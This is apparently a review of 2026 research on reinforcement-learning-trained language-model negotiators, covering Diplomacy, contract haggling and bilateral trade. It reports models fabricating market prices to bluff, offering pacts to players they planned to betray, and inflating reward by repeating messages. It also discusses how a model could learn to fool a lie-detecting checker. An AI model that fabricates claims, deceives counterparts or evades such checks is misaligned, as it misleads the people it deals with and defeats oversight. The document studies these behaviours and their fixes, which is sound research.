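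According to Good Start Labs, the model's average reward rose from 2.2 to 7.0 over 25 updates, while its average number of supply centres rose only from 3.9 to 4.9. The number of turns it took per game nearly doubled, and each turn could include a message or another command. Fifty messages earned as much reward as capturing a centre, not counting the bonus for holding it, so some of the extra reward may have come from sending more messages. These figures come from training, and the company did not run a separate test of the final model.

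To find out what had changed in the model's behaviour, Yan and colleagues ran the transcripts through a second language model, Gemma 3. They used a sparse autoencoder to break down Gemma's internal activity into thousands of features that often correspond to recognisable ideas, and looked for features that became more or less common as training went on.

One set of features showed that the model increasingly took on the character of an emperor, with royal titles, grand speeches and references to Napoleon, though nobody had asked it to. Its training text included a lot about Napoleon, so this character was readily available when it played France. The persona may have helped it win, or training may have reinforced it only because it appeared in some successful games.

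The model also began sending the same message several times, unsurprisingly, since each message earned a reward. More surprisingly, it also wrote duplicate entries in its private diary, which earned no reward. Yan and colleagues think the repetition spread from the rewarded action to a similar unrewarded one.

The model's language had drifted in style and purpose, but it was still readable and had not become a private code. A person would probably find it tiresome to receive the same imperial proclamation three times, and the reward did not depend on whether another player enjoyed the conversation.

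The researchers tested their descriptions of the changes by showing judges two short excerpts, one from early in training and one from late, and asking which came later. The judges answered first without help and then with a description as a hint. The hint about the imperial persona raised language-model judges' accuracy by 47 percentage points and human volunteers' accuracy by 35.

A different method, in which language models summarised whole games, suggested that the trained model increasingly offered pacts to players it secretly planned to attack. Giving language models this pattern as a hint did not significantly improve their accuracy ($p=0.653$), and volunteers did worse with a similar hint about deception than without one. A betrayal may unfold over several turns, which makes it hard to detect in short excerpts, so there is no good evidence either way on whether the model became more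 deceptive.

One of the two runs improved steadily and the other stopped improving. The main difference Yan and colleagues found was that the successful model had learned to use the command that ends a phase of the game. As with GPT-3.5 in Deal or No Deal, some of what looks like better diplomacy may come from learning to operate the software.

The researchers also gave an untrained model instructions with examples of ten behaviours that had become more common, including coalition building and ultimatums. It averaged 43.7 points over ten games with the examples, compared with 38.2 over ten games without them. The test was small, and it doesn't show which behaviours helped or whether they would work on people.

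### Negotiators that learn from other models

Much of the recent work on language-model negotiators also replaces self-play with fixed outside opponents. This prevents two learners from developing a private convention together, but a learner can still adapt too closely to the particular models it practises with.

Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, trained language models with 2.3 to 31 billion parameters to negotiate contracts as sellers. The buyers were GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, which were not trained. A seller's reward was its share of the possible value, between 0 and 1, if it closed a deal, and −0.3 if it didn't, minus small penalties for badly formed or very long negotiations. Even the worst possible deal was therefore better for the seller than no deal. A KL penalty also kept each seller fairly close to the language model it had started as.

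The researchers tested the sellers with two buyers not used in training, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra. At the same learning rate, training improved the score by 0.001 for the smallest model and 0.078 for the largest. At three times that rate, the 4.5-billion-parameter model gained 0.089, so small models can learn too.

The smallest model at ten times the original rate shows the risk of testing with only one kind of partner. It gained 0.050 on average, but it scored 0.175 more against GPT-5.6-Terra than against Claude, while the gap for other versions of the same size was between 0.032 and 0.079. Most of its improvement therefore came against a buyer from the same family as its training partners. It also began more than half of its turns with "I appreciate", and 92% of its turns contained stray fragments of computer code that the buyer could see. Tabacof and Joglekar tested only one buyer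 from each family, so they can't be sure that the family was the cause. Still, people probably differ from GPT-5.4-mini at least as much as Claude does.

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) combined self-play with an outside opponent. A buyer has a private maximum price $b$ and a seller a private minimum price $s$. A deal at price $p$ gives the buyer $b-p$ and the seller $p-s$, so both can gain only if $b$ is greater than $s$, and neither knows whether it is. The researchers first trained two models to imitate artificial self-play negotiations, then used reinforcement learning against a single, fixed, more capable model.

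Imitation roughly doubled the share of the gains that the models captured but reduced the number of deals. Reinforcement learning raised the number of deals again but lost some of the gains. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which did not distinguish between sensibly rejecting a deal and foolishly accepting one. A negotiator trained this way may look more cooperative because it closes more deals, when it has only become more reluctant to walk away.

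### Learning to bluff

The clearest evidence on honesty comes from negotiators developed at Microsoft Research. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) begin by arguing that language models trained to be pleasant assistants are too open and too quick to give in when they represent somebody else's interests. This is the opposite of the concern that machines will be deceptive.

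The starting model had 4 billion parameters and already averaged 0.583 out of 1 in Deal or No Deal, where failing to agree scores zero, so it must have been reaching deals regularly. But it lacked firmness. In one haggling game, a seller asked \$275 for an item and the model, as the buyer, had a target of \$209. It opened at \$209 and ended up paying \$275. After training, the model opened at \$150 in the same situation, moved to \$165, rejected \$250 and settled at \$190.

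The researchers trained the model separately in six kinds of negotiation, including haggling, job offers and scheduling meetings. The reward in each depended only on the final outcome for the model's side. The model's average score across the six rose from 0.389 to 0.619, about the same as the score of OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.1.

In the haggling game, the model first imitated sample negotiations and then learned from its own results. Before training, 53% of its messages as a buyer revealed its target price. After the imitation stage, only 1% did. Keeping that price private isn't dishonest, and a person who sends an agent to haggle would normally want it to do so.

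But the imitation stage also taught the model to support its offers by referring to market prices, which it did in 30% of its messages, up from 4%. The game gave no information about what similar items cost, so the model made some of these references up. Hua and colleagues describe this as learned bluffing and count it as a limitation of their method.

The model therefore learned to fabricate while copying examples, before it had learned anything from reward. Pretraining and human-like examples can teach dishonest habits as well as useful ones, much as Cicero seems to have copied people's excuses for not replying. The second stage could have removed the made-up prices only if they had lowered the score.

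In that second stage, the model used firm phrases such as "final offer" and "firm limit" more often, though it usually stayed polite. Such language rose from 3% of its haggling messages before training to 23% at the end, and from 2% to 43% in the job negotiations. Whether these phrases are honest depends on whether the model would really refuse a worse offer, and the researchers didn't count how often it gave way after using them.

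The six projects differ in ways that matter more than their scores.

| Project | Partner during training | Main test partners | What it shows about honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | A copy | People, copies and GPT-4 | Fewer false or inconsistent messages between copies |
| Wang and colleagues | A copy | Other language models | Not among its main measures |
| Yan and colleagues | Probably six fixed copies of Grok-4-fast | None for the trained model | No reliable evidence of a change |
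| Tabacof and Joglekar | Two fixed GPT models | Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra | Not among its main measures |
| Bergemann and colleagues | Imitated self-play, then one fixed model | Other language models | Not among its main measures |
| Hua and colleagues | Not named | Three opponents, not named | Invented market prices, fewer leaks of private limits |

Only Liao and colleagues focused their evaluation on people, and they used the oldest and weakest of the models. The projects with stronger negotiators mostly show how to get a good price from another AI system.

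That may not carry over to people. Bergemann and colleagues ran 15,000 negotiations between five leading models, and the one that made the most of demanding opening offers and gradual concessions got both the best prices and the most deals. By contrast, the stubborn bargaining agents of 2017 lost deals with people. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because those agents often repeated the same demand, while the newer ones make concessions. Bergemann and colleagues also cite a study of more than 25 million eBay negotiations in which more patient buyers got lower prices, so patience can help with people too. But making up a market price is riskier when negotiating with a person who can look up the real one.

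### Could training reward honesty itself?

None of the rewards described here includes honesty. Tabacof and Joglekar's sellers lose points for badly formed messages and for taking too long, but not for saying something false. Training will tend to make false statements more common if they improve the outcome. If they don't, a model may become more accurate without learning to be honest.

A designer could add a fine for false statements. Deal or No Deal is a convenient place to start because the software knows what every item is worth to each player. Suppose a lie about an item's value gains a model half a point on average. A checking program catches 80% of such lies but also wrongly flags 5% of honest statements. A fine of $f$ then costs a liar $0.8f$ and an honest player $0.05f$ on average, so lying stops paying when

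$$0.8f-0.05f>0.5,\qquad\text{or}\qquad f>0.67.$$

The less reliable the checker, the larger the fine has to be, and the more often honest players are fined by mistake. A model may also learn which lies the checker misses. This is a serious concern when the checker is another language model, because training would then reward statements that fool it.

The duplicate diary entries in the Diplomacy run suggest one reason for optimism. If a rewarded habit can spread to similar situations where it isn't rewarded, a model that learns to be accurate about item values might also become more accurate about things no program can check. But it might equally learn to be honest only about item values. Testing this would require conversations about matters where false statements aren't fined.

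Even a perfect checker of stated values would miss a player who feigns interest in items worthless to them by requesting those items. To discourage this tactic, the checker would have to assess what a request was likely to make the other player believe.
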